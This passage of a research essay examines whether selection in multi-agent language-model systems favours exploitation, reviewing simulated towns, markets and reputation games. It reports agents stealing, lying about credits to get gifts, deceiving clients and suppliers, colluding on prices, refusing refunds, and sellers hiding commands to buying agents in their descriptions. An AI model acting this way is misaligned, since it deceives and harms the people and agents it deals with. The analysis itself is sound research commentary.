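The result most likely to transfer to AI agents is that free-riding arises easily wherever the rules allow it. Tierra's parasite needed only one flipped bit and access to a neighbour's code. A language-model agent that can use other agents' tools or checked answers needs only to stop doing that work itself, and it may find this opportunity without a lucky mutation. What agents may read, run and take therefore deserves as much attention as their instructions. The experiment with weaker attacks suggests that reducing the gain from exploitation can help even where exploitation remains possible.

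The natural limits on parasites apply less well to language-model agents. Tierra's parasites could not reproduce without hosts, so they declined when hosts became scarce. A free-riding language-model agent can often go back to doing its own work when there is nothing left to take, then free-ride again later. Operators may also remove this limit by accident if they replace every bankrupt agent with a new, trusting one, because exploiters then never run out of victims.

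The frequencies and speeds in these experiments do not transfer to language-model agents either. The robots took about 50 generations to emit less light near food than elsewhere, while many experiments with language-model agents last only ten or twenty epochs. Random mutation is slow, and a model that understands the game could reach the same behaviour in one rewrite. Training may also have made the model reluctant to steal, which a random neural network is not, although selection could still favour prompts that weaken this reluctance.

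Most of these artificial creatures also lacked the means of cooperating that persistent agents have. The robots were reassigned to new groups every generation, and the agents in the world of 60,000 had no memory, so they could not reward a partner for past help or avoid a known attacker. Their predators may have faced less resistance than exploiters would among agents that remember each other. But a robot could only switch its light on or off, while a language-model agent can invent a convincing reason for a rival to go to the wrong place.

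## Evidence from persistent worlds of language-model agents

Several research groups have let language-model agents live together for days or for many generations, with memories, property and the ability to rob one another. Some of these societies became violent. The agents may have been disposed to violence from the start, they may have learned it from one another, or the violent ones may have left more descendants. Only the third explanation is selection, and it doesn't apply to the best-known of these worlds, where no agent left descendants.

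### Five worlds with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that their company ran for 15 days. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on a single model, a different one in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. Each agent kept a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent began with three. It could get more by winning its neighbours' votes for a grant, asking for a gift, or stealing up to ten from a nearby agent.

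The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents' instructions also explained what crime could achieve. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", which it could do by punching someone. The description of arson reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and the conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations". A model that takes role-play seriously might read this text as an invitation to commit crimes. All five worlds used the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have raised the overall level of crime.

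The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's blog post about the same runs.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The paper gives a lower figure for the mixed world, 237 offences. In both versions, crime and survival show no consistent relationship. The Gemini and Grok worlds each averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted, yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they neglected the actions needed to survive.

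Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to Emergence AI, crime levelled off at the same time as seven of the ten agents died, which left few criminals or victims.

### Deaths without descendants

No agent in these worlds could reproduce. A new one could appear only if 70% of the agents approved a proposal to create it, and none ever appeared. The mixed world came closest. Its town hall recorded a proposal for an agent called Lux as implemented, and two residents published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared.

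Without heredity, deaths could not keep making a trait more common. In the Gemini world, the same ten agents survived throughout, so any increase in their criminality must have come from their experience, their neighbours or their surroundings. It is unclear whether there was an increase. Akkil and colleagues describe the agents' crimes as accumulating almost linearly, whereas Emergence AI mentions repeated late escalation.

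Within hours of the start, one Grok agent had punched another, which hit back at once, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the agents' having had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. But differences between models that appear this early, under identical rules, are good evidence that the models started with different dispositions, or at least reacted differently to these particular instructions.

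Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcomes recurred, but their figures come from one representative run per world. They also used each company's cheaper models to save money, and they do not present the results as a ranking. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Adam Binksmith compares AI Village, a long-lasting group of 15 agents run by his non-profit AI Digest, to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study. The comparison also suits Emergence World. Observing such a world is more useful for discovering unexpected behaviour than for isolating its cause.

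### Whether misconduct spreads between models

Agents running on Claude committed no crimes in their own world but three in the mixed one. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but the details fit retaliation better. One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three crimes against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no crimes.

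This looks more like direct reciprocity than imitation. Nobody in the all-Claude world burned down anyone's home, so an agent willing to retaliate had nothing to retaliate against. Kade may have had the same disposition in both worlds. The numbers are also very small. Kade committed three offences in 4,122 actions in the mixed world and took only 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. At the same rate, and if offences were independent, it would have had about a one in four chance of committing none there. The other nine agents in the all-Claude world also committed none, so the difference between the worlds is probably real, but provocation is enough to explain it.

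Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. Offences made up 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but they compare ten Grok agents with three that had only some of the same roles. The first fights in the Grok world involved the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, and Gemini agents had both roles in the mixed world. A punch was also less likely to start a feud among neighbours who seldom hit back. Differences in role cannot fully explain the drop, since the risk researcher in the Grok world offended in 3.6% of its actions, compared with 0.07% for Kade, who had the same role. But Kade also had a different model and different neighbours, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

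Deepak Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes cascade in the same way. These acts could cluster without a spreading norm. A victim may punch back in retaliation, and two agents that steal on the same afternoon may both be short of credits. A better test would compare agents that saw a crime but were not harmed by it with agents that were elsewhere, to see whether the witnesses offended more in the following hours. The company has released logs of the runs, so other researchers could try this.

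The crime count also leaves out a form of exploitation that was most common in the Claude world. Agents there told neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the credit ledger showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other world, though some repeated one claim to several neighbours. In the mixed world, they confirmed no deception by a Claude agent. If the other agents there had corrupted the Claude agents, one might have expected more lying as well as more stealing, but the absence of confirmed lies is weak evidence because that world had only two Claude agents.

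### Worlds with births

*TerraLingua* (2026), a project of Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, let agents reproduce. Each run started with 20 agents on a grid, all using the same DeepSeek model. An agent lived for at most 100 time steps. It could give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or spend energy to produce a child. The child inherited its parent's scores on traits such as honesty, agreeableness and dominance, with random changes, and each agent's prompt described its traits. Agents could also write texts that others could read, edit or destroy, and these texts stayed on the grid after their writers died.

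The researchers ran eight conditions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps, and a run ended early if all the agents died. The table covers six of the conditions. In one of the other two, agents had no personality scores, and in the other, each text used some of their energy.

| Condition | Difference from the core condition | Average length of run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 |
| Unreadable texts | Agents could write texts but not read them | 2,251 |
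| No motivation | The prompt gave only the rules of the world | 1,590 |
| Long memory | Agents saw their last 20 steps instead of 1 | 755 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and a view of the last 20 steps | 419 |
| Creative | The prompt urged agents to create and innovate | 108 |

Agents shared energy in every condition, and altruistic acts often outnumbered purely individualistic ones. Conflict, killing and deception were rare, which the paper attributes to the cooperative training that such models receive. In one case of deception, an agent put up a notice that food was sparse in the south, and recorded in its private reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and have a clear path. Groups fought most in the abundance condition, which, like the earlier scarcity experiments, counts against a simple link between shortage and violence. But agents in the abundance condition also had longer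 memories, so plentiful food may not have caused the fighting.

*TerraLingua* meets all three conditions for selection, and an average core run lasted more than 16 full lifetimes. Its main results describe the agents' texts and behaviour rather than changes in honesty or dominance over the generations. Average scores alone would not show whether selection caused such changes, because scores can also drift by chance. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and has a 50% chance at each birth of shifting by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without the limits of the scale, honesty in a single line of descent would typically drift by about 0.85 over 16 births. A population descended from a few founders could therefore become much less honest by chance. Researchers would need a neutral control to show that selection favoured dishonesty. The condition without personalities cannot serve as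 one because it has no scores to compare.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, did follow the success of different dispositions. They simulated hunter-gatherers with GPT-4.1 mini, starting each run with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Self-focused agents had children but did not look after them.
- Kin-focused agents cared for relatives and treated everyone else as a means to an end.
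- Reciprocal agents cared for those who showed similar concern for others.
- Universal agents cared for everyone and rejected all violence, including revenge.

All the agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob and fight. When food was sufficient, interaction took little time and agents could see each other's types, kin-focused agents came to dominate. They avoided quarrels over sharing food and had children early. When interaction took a lot of time, self-focused agents took over, because the others spent too long negotiating. When types were hidden, both kin-focused and universal agents survived to the end. Reciprocal agents did badly in that setting because they punished cheats and other agents mistook them for selfish ones.

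These runs come closer to showing selection than Emergence World does. The instructions fix each agent's moral type, and the program makes the agent check its plans against that type, so agents cannot simply learn to be selfish. But with only two agents of each type at the start, each type had a one in four chance of taking over by luck, so detecting selection would take many runs.

The self-focused type was also handicapped by design, because newborns start with very little health and usually need their parents to feed them, which self-focused parents never do. Its defeat in the easiest setting is therefore weak evidence that exploitation fails. The kin-focused agents that won were not harmless to outsiders, since they helped non-relatives only when it was useful. This resembles the nepotism that Hendrycks expects of AIs.

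The three studies meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees.

| Study | Variation | Heredity | Differential copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Roles, and models in the mixed world | None | None, though some agents outlived others |
| *TerraLingua* | Personality scores | Yes, with mutation | Yes, but its effect on the scores is unknown |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four moral types | Yes, apparently by moral type | Yes, but hard to tell from chance |

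### Texts that outlive their writers

Customs in *TerraLingua* can also spread through shared texts, without descent. In the condition with unreadable texts, altruism fell and aggression per agent was higher than in any other condition, though still rare, with a language model labelling about one instance for every eight agents. These populations also lasted longest, so agents did not need shared texts to survive, though the texts may have helped them get along.

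In late July 2026 the company opened a world of this kind to the public. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) recounts how an agent named bad_troll stole 20 units of energy from a newborn neighbour and left a message boasting about it. The victim wrote a report on the theft and did not retaliate. Other agents tried to manipulate their readers, for instance by disguising instructions as sacred texts or system messages. One creed included an instruction for readers to copy it into everything they wrote, and it spread to 587 texts, 128 agents and seven family trees.

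Like the parasites in Tierra, the creed was copied through others' effort. Its writer may have gained nothing from the copying. If agents alter such texts as they copy them, selection can act on the texts themselves and favour the wording that readers are most likely to pass on, whether or not it benefits those readers.

Ideas that spread through reading can even work against those that spread through descent. One family in the public world kept up a culture of breeding quotas, and Cognizant traced the family through 117 generations. Selection could easily explain this culture, because families that accept a duty to breed should leave more descendants than families that refuse. But two of the culture's most widely read texts were manifestos against breeding. A manifesto can keep spreading even if the agents it persuades have no children, as long as other families keep producing readers.

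A norm can also change a lot as it spreads. The researchers planted a mock scripture with six commandments about how to rank well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 rules. A hostile faction then destroyed 98.6% of these writings, and a surviving text included instructions to tell the truth, show one's work and respect consent.

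Cognizant chose these stories because they were striking, and does not report how common theft or manipulation was. People also influenced some of the events. They planted the scripture, and because members of the public can add agents, someone may have given bad_troll its temperament along with its name. Researchers could test whether selection favoured theft in this world by comparing how many descendants thieves and their victims left, among agents that started with similar amounts of energy.

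## Evidence from markets that keep the profitable agents

The thieves in the simulated worlds chose to steal, but an agent in a market can harm its customers without choosing to, if the habits that make it profitable also make its work worse. Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether competition for income is enough to spread such habits, using agents that could not scheme because they did not know they were competing.

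### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for errors but charged 1 unit for every token, or word fragment, that an agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement started with 1,000 units and a rewritten copy of the system prompt from one of the five agents with the highest profit per round. Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary them but no information about which changes would increase profit.

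Under these rules, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent started with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, so in either market it lost more than 200 units a round and would go bankrupt in about the fifth round. In the neutral control, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition. A lineage is all the descendants of one of the 20 original agents.

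| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Lineages left at the end | Largest lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Every run in the market that fined errors ended with higher accuracy and longer answers than any run in the market that charged for tokens.

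The rise in the neutral control is not significant after correction for the 12 tests that Pilgrim and colleagues ran (p = 0.117), but it may still have occurred because the rewriting model tends to produce more careful prompts. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control, as did token use in the market where tokens cost money. Only the increase in token use in the market that fined errors could be due to rewriting alone. The fall to 10% is especially convincing, because selection had to overcome any bias towards careful prompts. The control probably exaggerates how much rewriting helped the market that fined errors, because that market replaced only about 19 agents per run, compared with 48 in the control, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times.

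### Why accuracy collapsed

Agents in the second market neither gained nor lost anything by being accurate. Accuracy fell along with token use because the two were correlated. With the model's separate reasoning step switched off, an agent could work through a sum only in its visible answer, so prompts that encouraged written working produced longer answers and more correct ones. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral control, at 0.78, so it comes from the model and not from selection.

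Suppose one agent guesses after 60 tokens and another works through the problem in 440. When tokens cost money, the first gains 40 units a round, while the second loses 340 and goes bankrupt in the third round. The careful agent disappears even though nobody has compared the two answers. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Late prompts in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

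The markets diverged because selection kept and copied different prompts, not because the agents acted strategically. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not adapt during a run. They all used the same model and began with almost the same accuracy, so their starting disposition cannot explain the divergence. The rewriting model had the same instructions in every condition.

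The lineages support this explanation. The market that charged for tokens replaced an average of 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the control. Yet in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Chance losses at the same replacement rate would not produce such a difference. The population was probably still changing when the runs ended, since the average agent wrote 160 tokens in the last round and lost 60 units by doing so.

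Agents that collect payment for worthless answers resemble the selfish AIs that Hendrycks expects, although none of them was pursuing its own interest. But the same process produced careful agents where errors cost money, which fits Boudry's view that the outcome depends on the selection criteria. The result is worrying mainly because charging for tokens looks harmless, and an operator who only wanted to reduce computing costs could have set up the second market.

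### Limits of the arithmetic market

Customers in this market kept paying for answers even though nine in ten were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone verifies their work, and suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens. Based on their averages, and with tokens at 1 unit each, the fine for an error would have to exceed roughly 337 units before an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens earned more than one with 10% accuracy and 160 tokens.

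The agents also did not trade or communicate, so the experiment cannot show whether they would come to exploit each other. It used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They also chose a task in which they already knew that longer answers tend to be more accurate, whereas operators may find it harder to anticipate correlations that nobody has measured. The experiment therefore shows that selection by profit can ruin a trait that nobody priced, but it does not show how often this would happen.

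### Deception through self-revision

In several other studies, competition changed agents' behaviour without selection among them. Ying and colleagues, for example, had bidding agents compete in pairs for 50 contracts. Each agent revised its own instructions once, after a single session, and none were copied. In one contract, a clothing brand needed a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise what the client wanted. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said.

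Among agents with no instructions about deception, win rates rose after self-revision from 2–10%, depending on the model, to 20–48%. These agents lied in 84–94% of sessions before the revision and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of an agent's statements that contained a lie also rose, by 12 to 20 percentage points. The tendency to deceive was thus largely present from the start, and self-revision strengthened it.

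The increase in wins is hard to interpret. The client had instructions to name one of the two bidders, yet before the revision the two bidders together won at most 12% of the contests. If every contest had a winner, two equal bidders would each win half, and none of these revised agents won as many as half.

Some agents received advice to stay honest when they revised their instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest. But an auditing model found falsehoods in about 40% of the statements by such agents. Gemini and Kimi K2 also made more false claims per session than agents without the advice, so their success is weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, which would mean that a few honest agents could not invade a population of deceivers, but testing that would require a population. Their results do suggest differences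 in win rate that selection could act on if clients never checked promises. In nine new scenarios, strategies that Gemini and Qwen3-Max developed with encouragement to deceive won every contest, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%.

### Training for an audience

Competition can also change a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred and, in the method shown here, on the audience's reasons as well. This training discards losing messages but does not remove or copy any agents.

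| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

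El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other changes were small, and Llama's social media disinformation fell. But nine of the ten measures rose even though the models had instructions to remain truthful.

Misleading an audience was less closely tied to winning it over than the paper's title implies. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40% after training, but the pitches won only 50.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. Training for approval can evidently increase false claims while adding almost no sales. Llama's sales pitches did become more persuasive, and in a test with real people the trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons. The audience in these experiments could not return a product that failed to match its description, so the training did not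 penalize false claims that persuaded the audience.

### Price collusion with a shared prompt

Agents can also harm customers by cooperating with each other. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, placed two sellers built on GPT-5.2 in simulated markets. The sellers could see each other's prices but could not communicate. After each set of markets, another language model read the full records and rewrote the prompt that both sellers shared to raise their total profit. There was no selection between the sellers.

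After three rounds of rewriting, total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit had moved closer to what it would earn if one company controlled both products (p = 0.03), and prices had become steadier. The final prompt told sellers to keep a stable price difference from their rival and avoid identical prices. The sellers were already charging more than the competitive price before the first revision, so the optimiser made existing collusion more stable.

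Language models had shown the same tendency with prompts written by people. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), a prompt that stressed long-run profit led to substantially higher prices than one that mentioned undercutting the competitor. Copies of an agent could inherit this kind of wording, but whether selection would favour high prices depends, as with extortion, on which agents an operator compares. Copying the top earners from the whole market may spread collusion, because sellers that keep prices high together can earn more than those in a price war. If the operator instead copies the winner of each pair, undercutting may spread, which benefits customers.

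### What pays when agents trade

Records of agents trading with each other show which behaviours might spread under selection by profit, even though none of the recorded agents are copied. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

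Businesses profited most from responding quickly. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a related test of search rankings, the competing businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the test does not show that a fast, bad offer would beat a slow, good one. But if customers' agents stop comparing once they receive an acceptable offer, selection by income would multiply fast sellers whether or not their work was good, much as charging for tokens multiplied agents that calculated carelessly.

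Giving customers more choice did not correct this. When the number of restaurant search results rose from 3 to 100, their benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o as their agent and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The income from fraud depended on which model was buying. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews, spread false warnings about competitors or hid commands to the buying agent in their descriptions. None of these tricks had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often redirected all payments to the cheating business, and fake awards and reviews also increased its income. Fraud would therefore spread among sellers that mostly face buyers who fall for these tricks. It would bring no advantage to sellers whose buyers resist them, but it could persist by chance unless those buyers also avoided known cheats.

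In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports four games. GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with an average of $10,530, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 ($8,094) and Grok 4.7 ($7,930). None of them colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus invented price histories, Grok concealed duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Cheating alone therefore cannot explain who won. GPT-6 Sol also earned the most when each model ran a machine without competitors, which suggests that it was better at running the business.

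An earlier set of games gives some evidence that treating customers fairly need not be costly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over six runs and still won, while Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. GPT-5.6 Sol did not always act in good faith either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

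GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 per run, roughly 1% of the $9,619 it averaged in the single-player version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. If refusing refunds raised profits by 1% and never drove customers away, agents that refused them would spread, but only slowly. Differences in business skill would usually matter more. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 deceived less than earlier Claude models and also earned less. These models differ in far more than honesty, so such comparisons cannot isolate how much honesty reduces profits. Running the same model with prompts that differ only in refund or supplier policy would be more informative.

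In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs start real businesses and compete for profit, but those listed were still losing money, so they offer no profitable behaviour to copy yet. The simulations rank AIs only by final bank balance. An operator who copied GPT-6 Sol because it ranked first would also copy its habit of keeping goods it hadn't paid for, even if that habit had contributed nothing to its success.

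## Reputation, partner choice, punishment and population structure

Fraud in the simulated markets was profitable only against buyers who fell for it. Operators can also make exploitation less profitable by letting agents share records, refuse partners or punish one another, and by deciding which agents meet. In 2006 Martin Nowak brought together five mechanisms that allow cooperation to evolve and gave a simple condition for each, comparing the cost *c* of helping with the benefit *b* to the recipient, as in the donation game.

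| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness *r* between partners exceeds 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | The chance *w* of another round exceeds 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | The chance *q* of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | Each agent has fewer than 3 neighbours (*k*) |
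| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | The maximum group size *n* is less than twice the number of groups *m* |

The two reciprocity conditions guarantee only that an established cooperative population can resist a few defectors. Under the other three conditions, cooperators do better than defectors even when cooperators are rare. The network and group conditions also assume that payoffs only slightly affect copying, and the group condition assumes that groups rarely split. Each calculation includes only one kind of cooperator and one kind of defector, so none of them accounts for extortioners or for agents that fake a good record.

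### Justified and unjustified refusal

In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others. Suppose cooperators help everyone except known defectors, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. A cooperator then gains *b* from being helped and loses *c* by helping, while a rare defector gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average, because only donors who don't know its record help it. The cooperator does better if *q* exceeds *c*/*b*.

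This calculation assumes that donors can recognise a defector, which is difficult. Image scoring, the simplest kind of record, counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that this method cannot distinguish an agent that refuses to help a known defector from one that exploits an honest partner. Refusing to help a defector therefore damages an agent's own standing, so agents do better to help everyone, and once most of them do, defectors can spread.

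A better record takes the recipient's reputation into account. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that a norm of this kind emerges in an evolutionary model. Under this norm, called stern-judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Stern-judging is one of the "leading eight", the norms that can keep cooperation stable in the standard model with good and bad reputations. Under all eight, a good agent that refuses a bad one remains good.

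### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop such norms themselves. Each of 12 agents wrote a short strategy and started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give any part of their holdings to a partner, who received double. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. A donor saw what share of its holdings the recipient had last given to another agent, what share that other agent had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived, and six newcomers wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

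Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. Agents in the successful runs gave away 50% to 54% of their holdings in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the runs that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

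It is doubtful that selection caused the rise. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six of the ten generations, which could easily happen by chance. The newcomers in that run were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. Both patterns would appear if Claude tended towards generosity whenever it wrote a strategy and GPT-4o tended away from it. Pilgrim and colleagues add that strategic reasoning may also have contributed, because the agents knew the rules and could plan around them. A neutral control, in which six randomly chosen agents survived and gave advice, would have shown how much generosity could change through the models' own tendencies alone.

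The experiment provides some evidence about what a record must contain. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. The longer chain may have helped agents tell justified from unjustified refusals, or just shown them how generous everyone else was.

### Newer models and public gossip

The companies ranked differently in later experiments. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four later Western models in the pair experiments, although OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. The games differ, so the change may not be entirely due to the models.

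*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a retest. Agents again never met the same partner twice, but the recipient could post a public message about the donor. All the agents had instructions to pursue their own interests. Without these messages, six of the eight models never helped anyone. With them, five models helped in at least 94% of cases, and the other three in 60% to 73%.

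The reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even if agents could gossip. Theory predicts this because a good reputation is worthless in the last round. Everyone therefore defects then, which makes reputation worthless in the round before, and so on back to the start. In an endless game, cooperation can be stable if agents value the next round's payoff at more than *c*/*b* of the present one's.

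Each agent in these games made only four decisions as a donor, and no agents were copied or removed. The results show that current models can use reputation when it is in their interest, but they do not show that selection would preserve this behaviour.

### How models judge one another

An agent that uses gossip needs a norm for interpreting it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused others, using 43,200 short descriptions. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about how to treat bad recipients. The researchers then simulated populations of 100 that applied different norms. In these simulations, recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and everyone held the same view of each member's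 reputation.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern-judging, and its norm produced the most cooperation. But when each simulated individual kept its own opinions of the others, cooperation under Llama's norm fell almost to zero. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about anyone who helps it, so one mistake can divide a whole population. The norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but lost much less of it when opinions were private. A strict norm therefore suits a platform with one central record, but a cruder norm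 may work better for agents that keep private notes.

Instructions don't necessarily improve the norm a model uses to judge others. When Pires and colleagues told four models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which, when reputations were public, sustained about half as much cooperation as stern-judging.

In groups, an agent must also decide what to do when only some of the others have bad reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, analysed a public goods game with three players. Under the most robust norms, good agents contribute if both of the others are good and withhold if exactly one is bad. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made judgements similar to those of image scoring. When given more background about reputation, they approved more readily of withholding help if both others were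 bad, but they seldom approved if only one was. By this analysis, groups that relied on the models' judgements would be vulnerable to free-riders.

Wei and colleagues tested the rule in groups of three and four, but it would be hard to apply in large groups. If 2% of agents have a bad reputation by mistake, a member of a group of three finds both others in good standing 96% of the time. In a group of 64, all 63 others would be in good standing only 28% of the time, so contributions would stop in most groups.

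They also found that some otherwise successful norms can trap a population in general defection. This happens when the share of agents with good reputations falls below a critical level, if agents have little chance of repairing a bad reputation and are wrongly judged bad much more often than wrongly judged good. Giving agents a way to regain good standing removes the trap.

### False reports and new names

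A false accusation makes agents refuse an honest partner, which reduces the reward for honesty. If donors wrongly believe an honest agent to be a defector with probability *e*, the condition for reputation becomes

(1 − *e*)(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, donors must recognise a real defector at least 33% of the time if there are no false accusations, 47% if one in five honest agents is falsely accused, and 67% if half are. These thresholds are still optimistic, because they assume that refusing to help a falsely accused agent doesn't harm the refuser's own reputation.

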